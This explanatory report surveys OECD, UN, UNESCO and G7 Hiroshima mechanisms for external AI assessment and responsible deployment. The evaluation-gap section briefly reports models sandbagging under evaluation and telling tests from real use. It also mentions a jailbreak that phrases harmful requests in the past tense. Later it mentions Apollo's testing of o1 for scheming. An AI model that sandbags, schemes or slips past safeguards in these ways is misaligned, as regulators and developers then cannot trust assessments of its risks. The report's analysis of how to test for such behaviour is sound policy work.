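# International standards for external AI assessment through the OECD and the United Nations

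## What external assessment is and what intergovernmental bodies can do

External assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by people the company does not employ. For example, an outside laboratory might test whether a model can write working malware, or an outside firm might check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Interest in external assessment has grown with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. A hospital in one country may use a model to answer patients' questions while a bank in another uses the same model to write software.

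A few countries develop most of these models, which are used almost everywhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that the United States developed 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%. But rules on assessment apply only within the state or bloc that made them. One government may require an external assessment before release, another may only encourage it, and a third may have no policy.

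Intergovernmental bodies, organisations whose members are states, exist partly to deal with such mismatches. Two of them, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN), already work on AI and have spent decades setting standards in other fields.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Another is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. Red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing, which makes their work more thorough but harder to repeat. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's findings depend on its make-up, its instructions and the tools available to the model, and that finding no problems does not show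 that the risk is low.

An audit is a check of an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard. If a developer has promised to test every new model for its usefulness to bioweapon makers, an auditor checks the records to see whether the tests took place, whether they came before release, and whether anyone acted on the results. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, to include reviews of models and a company's reviews of itself.) Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Somebody has to set a pass mark for certification, whereas an evaluation can report a score and leave the judgement to the reader.

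The assessor, the person or body that carries out the assessment, also needs to know exactly what is being examined. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Most of the official definitions were derived from the OECD's, and they did not clearly distinguish a "model" from a "system". The paper proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers set during training, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. The distinction can matter a good deal in practice. In a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material, the court faulted the developer of the system, not the underlying model. An assessor who had examined only the model might well have missed the problem.

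That case also shows why it helps to distinguish the developer, which builds a model, from the deployer, which puts it to use. Responsible deployment means identifying, reducing, monitoring and disclosing the risks of releasing and using a model. The developer and the deployer both have a part in this, and much of the work starts after the first assessment.

### From standard to regulator

Lawmakers can require AI to be fair or safe, but an assessor cannot test for fairness without more specific instructions. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe how these instructions are developed. A legislature sets the broad requirement. A standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), turns it into specific requirements and sets a procedure for testing each one. Researchers and companies supply the measuring tools, and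 a certifier decides whether the system has met the criteria. The standards are often the weak point. On Agarwal and Nene's account, the European Union's AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method, so two assessors can both follow the law and assess the same product differently.

Someone must also confirm that an assessor is competent and independent enough to assess. Accreditation is a formal finding that it is. When a laboratory tests a kettle for electrical safety, an accreditation body has usually inspected the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, so a regulator can rely on the test report without repeating the test. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts assessments made under another's authority.

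Much of this chain is still missing for general-purpose AI. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks. But Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow these frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does set some criteria for outside evaluators.

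### One model in three countries

Suppose a developer in country A sells a model at home and in countries B and C, and each country requires its own assessment before release. Each assessment takes six weeks and costs the developer $1 million in fees, computing time and engineers' hours, so assessing one release costs $3 million. If the developer updates the model four times a year, it needs 12 assessments a year, or 80 if it sells in twenty countries. With full mutual recognition it would need four, plus some tests that depend on local conditions. For example, safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data, so C has a good reason to test the model in its own language whatever A has found.

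Companies run into trouble even earlier, when they try to work out what applies to them. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describe firms that do not know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They propose "regulatory interoperability", meaning intentional overlap and consistency between countries' rules.

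The three assessments would often fail to add up to a fuller picture that might justify the cost of repetition. Suppose all three assessors use the same 100 hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. A's assessor allows one attempt per task and reports a success rate of about 20%. B's assessor allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works, so the expected rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. C's assessor leaves the developer's safeguards switched on, the model refuses most of the requests, and the reported rate is 5%. All three figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the headline numbers could not tell that they described the same model.

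Evaluators call drawing out a model's full abilities "capability elicitation". UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published points of consensus from an international network of government institutes. One is that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and state what elicitation they did. That would let a careful reader see why A and B disagree. But to make the numbers comparable, the assessors would have to agree beforehand on the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. Even governments that test together find this hard. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists the reproducibility of tests and the need for common definitions among the challenges.

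Now suppose that C has no assessors. Its regulator receives a summary of A's report and has to trust that the assessor was competent and did not depend on the developer's goodwill, that the summary leaves out nothing awkward, that the version on sale in C is the one tested, and that results in A's language hold in C's. C has little means of checking, because developers disclose only part of what they know about their training data, internal tests and the safety problems they encountered. Building a comparable model to study would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

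*Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026), by the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that to escape this position a developing country would need to decide what to assess and which techniques to use, set its own criteria, pay for skills and infrastructure, and pool resources with other countries. Richer states have gaps too. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, describes challenges that restrict the growth and quality of the country's market for outside assessors. NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes, addresses its guidance to third-party evaluators on the grounds that governments inside and outside the network will need them.

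### The evaluation gap

If A, B and C agreed on a method, their results would be comparable. But Bengio and colleagues write that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. They call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer and earn a score that overstates its ability. Scores can also understate ability. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call "sandbagging", and models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. For an assessor looking for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high.

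Even a sound benchmark may miss problems that appear in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found that models with strong scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

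External assessment is also difficult because nobody can list every way a general-purpose model might fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A tester who had not thought of that trick would have recorded the safeguard as sound.

Findings like these show that the gap exists, but a regulator cannot use them to work out how much to discount a given score. Developers of aircraft or nuclear plants often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, which limits how much of another industry's certification regime a government could copy.

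Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, sees a consensus emerging that the gap needs closing, even among jurisdictions that regulate AI in very different ways. Tiedrich was also a senior adviser to the Safety Report, so this opinion is not entirely independent of it. Better tests would help, but in the meantime the gap complicates the case for mutual recognition. Suppose any one assessor has a 30% chance of missing a serious hazard. If three assessors work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3³, or under 3%. If the other two simply accept the first assessor's result, the chance remains 30%. Repeating the assessment helps less if all three use the same flawed benchmark, as they may well do, but some duplication is probably worth paying for while the tests remain this weak.

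### What the OECD and the UN can issue

The OECD is a Paris-based group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, including the United States, Japan, Korea and much of Europe. Twenty states founded it by a treaty signed in December 1960. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as "Key Partners", which take part in policy discussions without being members. All 193 member states of the UN sit in its General Assembly. The UN system also includes specialised agencies, such as the ITU and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), each with its own founding treaty and membership.

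The instruments that these bodies can produce differ greatly in what they require of a state.

| Instrument | States it reaches | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Decision | All OECD members except those that abstain | Carry it out, once they have completed their own constitutional procedures |
| OECD Recommendation | OECD members, and non-members that choose to adhere | Nothing in law; adherents make a political commitment to do their best |
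| Treaty concluded through the OECD or the UN | States that become parties to it | Keep its terms as a matter of international law |
| UN General Assembly resolution | All UN members | As a rule, nothing in law |
| Standard of a UN specialised agency | Members of that agency | Whatever the agency's founding treaty requires |

The standards covered by the last row vary widely in how binding they are. ITU technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into its own law. An ICAO member that departs from one of the organisation's standards must notify it of the difference.

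In the three-country example, suppose that A and B belong to the OECD and C does not. The OECD's strongest tool would be a Decision requiring members to accept one another's assessments. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) requires mutual agreement for a Decision, so a single member can block it. A member can also abstain, and the Decision then applies only to the other members. Country A, where the developer is based, could therefore let the Decision pass without being bound by it. C would not be bound unless it made a separate agreement with the OECD, which the Convention allows. Similarly, the United States is a member and China is not, so an OECD Decision could bind at most one of the two countries that produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024.

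Recommendations gain wider adoption because they require less of governments. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 47 governments that adhere to it, nine of them from outside the OECD. The Recommendation recommends that governments review their "assessment mechanisms" for AI and promote global technical standards, but not that they have anyone outside the developer examine a model.

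A General Assembly resolution would reach A, B and C. But Article 10 of the United Nations Charter allows the Assembly to "make recommendations" to members, so a resolution could not compel B to accept a certificate issued in A. The Assembly can also create new bodies by resolution, as it did with its scientific panel on AI, and some international lawyers argue that a recommendation can gain legal weight if states keep acting on it. E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* notes the common complaint that relying on recommendations makes the Assembly a talking shop, but this is a little unfair for both these reasons.

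*Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a paper by the Brazilian think tank Instituto Talanoa, notes that the OECD has no sanctions for breach of any of its instruments, including its binding Decisions. It relies on pressure from other members, who can compare performance openly. This pressure is organised through peer review, in which states examine another state's rules and practice under an agreed method. The OECD has more leverage over countries that want to join, because its committees review a candidate's willingness and ability to implement OECD instruments. The OECD lists eight countries in accession talks, including Brazil and Indonesia but not China.

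### Five questions about any assessment scheme

The legal form of an instrument explains only part of how an assessment scheme works. Five further questions cover the rest, whether the product is a pesticide, an aircraft or an AI model.

1. Who writes the standard? A developer that sets its own pass mark can hardly fail. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and they chose different risks and different thresholds.

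2. Who does the assessing? It may be a government institute, a private firm that the developer pays, or the developer's own staff with outsiders looking on. Money is one source of dependence. Access is another, because an assessor who needs the developer's permission to see the model has a reason to stay on good terms.

3. Who checks the assessors? An accreditation body can inspect a laboratory, and foreign governments can review the accreditation body. Without some check of this kind, B has no particular reason to believe a report from A.

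4. Who must accept the result? If B's regulator remains free to ignore A's certificate, the developer may have to pay for the same test again.

5. What follows failure? The answer may differ for a model that fails its test, an assessor who does careless work, and a state that neglects its duties. A regulator can keep a product off the market, and an accreditation body can strike off a laboratory, but a state may face nothing worse than a critical report. For general-purpose AI even the first of these is mostly unsettled: Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

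## OECD and UNESCO guidance on responsible deployment

International guidance on releasing and using AI responsibly is mostly voluntary. The OECD's two main instruments are its Recommendation on AI, which sets broad principles, and a 2026 guide that gives companies practical steps. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has its own recommendation, along with tools for assessing AI projects and whole countries. None of these can keep a model off the market, but the OECD's guide is linked to a system for hearing complaints against companies.

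### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD wrote its Recommendation in about a year. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities took part. The group met four times, the committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it that May. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation.

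The OECD's five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and the rule of law; transparency; safety and security; and accountability. They apply to "AI actors", which include both developers and deployers. An AI actor should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, explain what it can and cannot do, and give anyone the system harms enough information to challenge the result. It should also keep records of the data and decisions behind the system and manage risks from design to retirement. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that misbehaves. Many of these duties carry a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context", so two companies could do very different amounts of work and both plausibly claim to have complied.

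The Recommendation has affected law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. The wording adopted in November 2023 defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

The law firm White & Case says the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act is based on the OECD's but not identical to it. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as features that vary between systems, while the Act includes them in the definition itself. White & Case finds that the Act's wording leaves substantial doubt, and in February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines to clarify it. The OECD argues that its definitions encourage interoperability between countries,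 and to some extent they probably do. A shared definition helps a company work out whether a law applies to its product, but it does not specify what an assessor should test.

### Six steps for companies

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, first adopted in 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, employment and bribery. Under them, companies should look for harms connected with their business and deal with them, a process called due diligence. The OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI applies this approach to AI. The OECD released it at the India AI Impact Summit, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian office that promotes the Guidelines.

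The OECD addresses three groups of companies. The first supplies inputs such as data, computing power and investment. The second designs, builds, releases or operates AI systems, and the third uses them in its own work. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available, so a hospital that buys a chatbot is a user, whereas the EU's AI Act would call it a deployer.

The OECD sets out six steps, with suggestions for outside involvement along the way:

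1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management. The company adopts a policy, sets thresholds for risk and gives senior managers responsibility for it. It might also appoint independent experts to an oversight committee.

2. Identify and assess harms. The company scans broadly, then studies the most significant risks in depth. It ranks them by likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. The company should consult outside experts and affected people, and could let some of them take part in tests.

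3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harms. A developer might filter unsafe requests, release a model in stages or suspend it. The OECD encourages developers to support outside researchers who assess systems after release. Companies that use AI in their products could run independent tests where this is technically feasible.

4. Track the results. For example, the company can commission periodic reviews or audits, either internal or by a third party.

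5. Communicate. The company publishes the significant risks it found, what it did about them and details of its evaluations, with allowance for commercial confidentiality.

6. Help to put things right. If the company caused or contributed to a harm, it should try to restore the people affected to their earlier position. One possible mechanism is an audit of the algorithm by an independent panel.

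How much a company should do about a harm depends on its part in it. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a firm designs software to monitor workers' productivity and mood, and sells it to a customer that has already been fined for union-busting. The customer uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the design made abuse likely and the customer's record was a warning. If a university with no such record had secretly used the same software on its staff, the seller would not have substantially facilitated the harm.

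Most of the steps therefore include outside checks, but nearly always as an option. At step 4, a company can follow the guidance by either reviewing itself or hiring an auditor. The OECD sets neither a pass mark nor qualifications for auditors.

The guidance does not create mutual recognition either. Its tables match each step to provisions in other frameworks, 18 of them at step 1, including the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI and ISO's management standards. This should save a company some searching, but the OECD warns that the tables do not establish equivalence. The guidance comes closer to shared assessment with its idea of "control points", the few companies on which many others depend, such as the developers of the largest models. If a control point does its own due diligence properly, its customers can rely on that to some extent and need not each investigate every company in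 the chain. This reliance depends on somebody having checked the control point, which the OECD assumes will usually have happened through audits, public reporting or regulation.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

Every government that adheres to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises must set up a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints. There are 52 NCPs. Anyone can complain to an NCP about a company operating in or from its country, even if the harm happened elsewhere. NCPs can therefore hear complaints about some companies from countries that don't adhere to the Guidelines. In 2025, for instance, the French NCP found against Shein, the Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer.

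A complaint goes through up to five stages. If several countries are involved, their NCPs first agree which of them will lead. The lead NCP then decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers to mediate. Whether or not the two sides agree, it publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. Finally, it is expected to check what the company did afterwards. The Ireland NCP states that NCPs cannot impose sanctions, directly provide compensation or force anyone into mediation.

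National Contact Points (NCPs) received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). They closed 56 cases that year, 30 of which they had accepted. They facilitated agreements in seven cases and issued findings in another seven, each time against the company. Concluded cases took 29 months on average, compared with the recommended 12 to 14. In 29 months, a developer that updates its model four times a year would release nine or ten new versions.

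In the clearest AI case so far, an international alliance of app-based transport workers complained to the Dutch NCP in April 2021 about Uber drivers' pay and safety and the company's practice of blocking their accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. The OECD reports that in May 2025 the NCP found that Uber had not done adequate due diligence on drivers' earnings or properly consulted drivers, and that its methods for deactivating accounts fell short on transparency and non-discrimination. On deactivation, the NCP pointed to the risks of algorithmic decisions and to alleged racial bias. It recommended clearer explanations and an effective way for drivers to complain.

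Binding law can add a penalty, as a separate case shows. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions to deactivate drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The fine followed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers under EU data protection law, and did not result from the NCP's findings. Uber disputes part of the decision, saying it never automated permanent deactivations and deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. Uber also plans to appeal, Gilbert (2026) reports in *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*. The legal process was no faster than the NCP's, since the drivers first complained in 2020.

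Complaints can also stall. In December 2021, 16 Rohingya complainants asked the Irish NCP to mediate with Facebook over the platform's part in spreading hatred in Myanmar. They wanted the company to fund education in a refugee camp. OECD Watch, a civil society network that follows such complaints, records a transfer to the US NCP in June 2022 and no later outcome. Neither this case nor Uber's concerned a general-purpose model.

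### UNESCO's Recommendation and its tools

All 193 of UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States was not then a member. It rejoined in 2023 and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Of the two largest producers of AI models, the OECD includes only the United States, and UNESCO will include only China if the United States leaves as planned.

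UNESCO's text is longer and more specific than the OECD's. It rules out the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and has chapters on subjects such as health, education and gender. UNESCO also goes further on outside checks, saying that governments should set up a procedure, particularly for public authorities, to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and that this should include external review. But it does not say who is competent to do the review, and a government that ignores the provision faces no penalty.

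To help governments act on this, UNESCO published two tools in 2023. The Ethical Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for teams, mainly in public bodies, that plan to buy or build an AI system. The team describes the project and the people it will affect, then works through UNESCO's principles, recording possible harms and how it will deal with them. The Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a whole country's laws, economy, research, infrastructure and social conditions, and leads to a report with recommendations for the government. By 2025 UNESCO had worked on readiness assessments with more than 70 countries. These assessments can show whether a country has a data protection law or enough trained engineers, for example, but they do not examine any company's model.

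### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a public hospital wants to use a chatbot built on a general-purpose model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The hospital decides to follow all three instruments.

| Stage | OECD Recommendation | OECD due diligence guidance | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chatbot | Apply risk management from the start | Ask the supplier what risks it found and what it did about them | Complete an Ethical Impact Assessment, with external review |
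| Before patients use it | Make sure that staff can override it or shut it down | Test it independently where feasible | Where necessary, have a research ethics committee review it |
| In use | Tell patients that they are dealing with AI | Monitor it and review the results | Leave final decisions on diagnosis and treatment to people |
| After a patient is harmed | Give the patient enough information to challenge the answer | Help to put things right if the hospital caused or contributed to the harm | The state should see that the harm is investigated and redressed |

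A hospital that did all this would be better prepared than one that only signed the contract. For example, its pharmacists might ask the chatbot 300 common questions in each language patients speak, and find that it gives wrong doses in one of them. The hospital could then switch off that language and ask the supplier for a fix. But the table includes no limit on wrong answers, so another hospital could see the same results and go ahead.

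The hospital may also struggle to get answers from the developer, because it is one small customer among thousands. In that case, the OECD suggests using outside sources, such as academic studies or firms that rate AI safety. It suggests leaving a supplier only as a last resort, and accepts that this may be impossible because so few companies make general-purpose models. If the patient complained to an NCP, the complaint would more likely be against the developer, because a single public hospital is unlikely to count as a multinational enterprise.

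### Does voluntary guidance change conduct?

Governments have taken up the OECD's work. The EU borrowed its definition, and a growing number of countries refer to its due diligence standards in law and policy. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy. The committee responsible for the Recommendation also drew up the report, so the assessment was not independent.

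The evidence on companies is weaker. By 2023, four years after the Recommendation, 47 of the 150 companies in a benchmark of the digital sector (31%) had published AI principles. Investors had been pressing companies that had none, and the OECD credits them with helping to persuade 14 more to publish. The count does not show whether the 47 acted on their principles. The due diligence guidance is too new to assess fairly.

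Critics' main objection is that nobody routinely verifies compliance. A company can say that it follows the guidance without submitting anything for inspection, and an NCP usually steps in only when someone complains. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, reports in *Filing a complaint at the NCP* that some NCPs have rejected complaints about harms that had not yet happened. That would be a serious gap for AI, because assessments are largely meant to find dangers before release. FIDH adds that some NCPs reject a complaint when the company refuses to mediate, which in effect gives the company a veto. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch criticises the guidance for not setting out the wide range of harms that AI can cause, but still considers it a useful resource.

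Follow-up is weak even after a complaint succeeds. Of the cases that NCPs concluded in 2024, 16 included plans for a later check, but NCPs reported only six such checks in 2025. In two of these, the company had carried out all the recommendations, in two it had carried out none, and in two the NCP drew no conclusion. NCPs must now undergo peer review, but the reviews examine how the offices work, not whether companies comply.

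An NCP finding can hurt a company without a formal penalty. In *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed*, the labour-law scholar van der Neut (2025) describes four ways this could happen to a company like Uber. Bad publicity could damage its reputation, auditors could apply the Guidelines when they review its social and environmental record, campaigners could use the finding to win commitments from it, and claimants could cite the finding in court to show what a vague legal duty requires. The last could matter most, because courts, unlike NCPs, can award damages.

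The case of Bonsucro, a body that certifies sustainable sugar, provides some evidence for the reply. Campaigners complained in March 2019, and in 2022 the British NCP found that Bonsucro had readmitted a Thai sugar company without adequate due diligence on alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. The NCP followed up in September 2024, the parties resumed talks in January 2025, and they later reached an agreement on the underlying issues.

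## The Hiroshima reporting framework run by the OECD

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, which the OECD also runs, goes slightly further than the due diligence guidance. Organisations that build or use advanced AI fill in a common questionnaire about how they manage its risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

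### From code of conduct to questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December, its digital ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying risks, labelling AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards. The first action calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". It mentions red-teaming as one method but does not specify who counts as independent, how much of the testing outsiders should do or what result would be good enough.

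In March 2024 the G7 agreed to monitor, with the OECD's support, how organisations applied the code, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study by the American research groups Brookings Institution and Center for Democracy and Technology. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the framework at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped shape the first version of the framework, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Microsoft also worked on the second version, according to IT Brief Australia. It makes sense to consult developers because they know which questions they can realistically answer, but they also have an interest in easy questions. Even so, Bogen and colleagues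 found that fewer than half of the 17 had filed a report in the first round.

### What the OECD asks and what it checks

An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, in a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, or in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that has merged its work with the OECD's. Chinese developers are therefore ineligible. Organisations in Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates are also ineligible, although their governments have joined a "Friends Group" of countries that support the process.

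The first version had 39 questions on seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. governance and the handling of incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. safety research and investment
7. wider benefits to society

Most questions called for a written answer. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* puts the time needed at three to four hours, though several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating their departments was hard. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the blank form for that version, organisations had to say whether and how they used "external independent expertise" to assess risks. The same box asked whether third parties could report incidents and vulnerabilities to them, so a company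 could mostly describe its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws.

Before publishing a report, the OECD's staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", although they may privately ask for more information. An organisation that completes the form and commits to the code appears on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD warns that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

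The only penalty is removal from that list, which the OECD can impose on an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, knowingly supplies inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report. The OECD does not look for false statements, so it would usually have to rely on a journalist, a former employee or a rival to find them. The scheme has no assessors to accredit, and no regulator has to accept a report as evidence.

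### The first round of reports

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had filed reports, nine of them Japanese and seven American. Several of the largest AI developers took part, as did telecoms companies, consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea.

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which it published that September. Many organisations described red-teaming, according to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of highly capable models had also set capability thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Only some larger firms were trying out technical labels for AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Several participants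 said the exercise helped them internally because their technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what. All these findings are based on what organisations reported about themselves.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed some people who had designed or used the framework. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the survey does not represent the AI industry as a whole. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, though the study is not especially favorable to large developers.

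The reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took other approaches. A bank choosing between two suppliers might therefore find that one described how it tested a model and the other described its general ethics policy, so the bank couldn't tell which had tested more thoroughly.

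The claims were also hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Some of the best-known developers, which could have given the most detail, relied heavily on links to their own documents. A company can edit a linked page after filing its report, so its answers may change without any record.

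### Two answers on external testing

On 15 April 2025 the OECD's site published reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Both companies had to say how they tested systems before release and whether they used independent outside experts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Several paragraphs in the report | A reference to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website |
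| Outside assessors named | The US and UK AI safety institutes, and the independent laboratories METR and Apollo | None in the report |
| Example given | More than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch | None in the report |
| Where to find results | In documents published with its models, "where possible and relevant" | In the Transparency Hub and the documents it links to |

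OpenAI gives a more useful answer because it names the laboratories and what they examined, so a reader can look up the work. Apollo, for instance, tested the o1 model for "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI does not say in the answer what the assessors found, whether it paid them or whether their findings ever delayed a release. Anthropic refers the reader to another site, where it states that it uses both internal and external red-teaming.

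However, a short answer is only weak evidence that a company's testing is poor. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's whole report was 10 pages long and OpenAI's was 30. These lengths mostly reflect the companies' choices about where to publish information. Both companies filed new reports in 2026, using a different questionnaire.

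### Version 2.0 and AI agents

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version includes several changes that participants and outside researchers had suggested. Some questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one applies it. The form also marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers.

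OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version. Fewer than half of them appeared on the OECD's list of new reports by 19 November, and Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those missing. *Inside AI risk management* gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for inclusion in the OECD's next full analysis, so they still have time. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and the OECD has listed four more since. Nine of the 31 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year. No French organisation had reported in 2025, so a government's encouragement may well make a difference.

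The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is more specific about external assessment. An organisation that ticks the box for "independent third-party red teaming" has to say whether one of the government AI institutes took part. Organisations also describe who decides whether to release a system and what evidence they need. The OECD gives independent external testing as an example of such evidence.

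The tick-box question makes it possible to count the organisations that report using outside testers, which was difficult when they all answered in prose. But a tick could mean two days' work by a consultant or three months' work by a government laboratory. The answer does not include the assessor's name, the model version, the date or the findings, so a regulator in another country could not use it in place of a test report.

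The 31 reports also contain early evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps, often using other software. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 (77%) reported specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 described how their risk management covers agents from design to retirement. Only eight (31%) described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other systems it connects to. One of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees. Some of the other 18 may do this too but not have reported it.

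As in the AlienChat case, the risk can come from the system rather than the model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft replies for a nurse to approve, then allows it to change prescriptions. An error the nurse would have caught can now reach a patient. An assessor who tested only the model would get the same result before and after the change.
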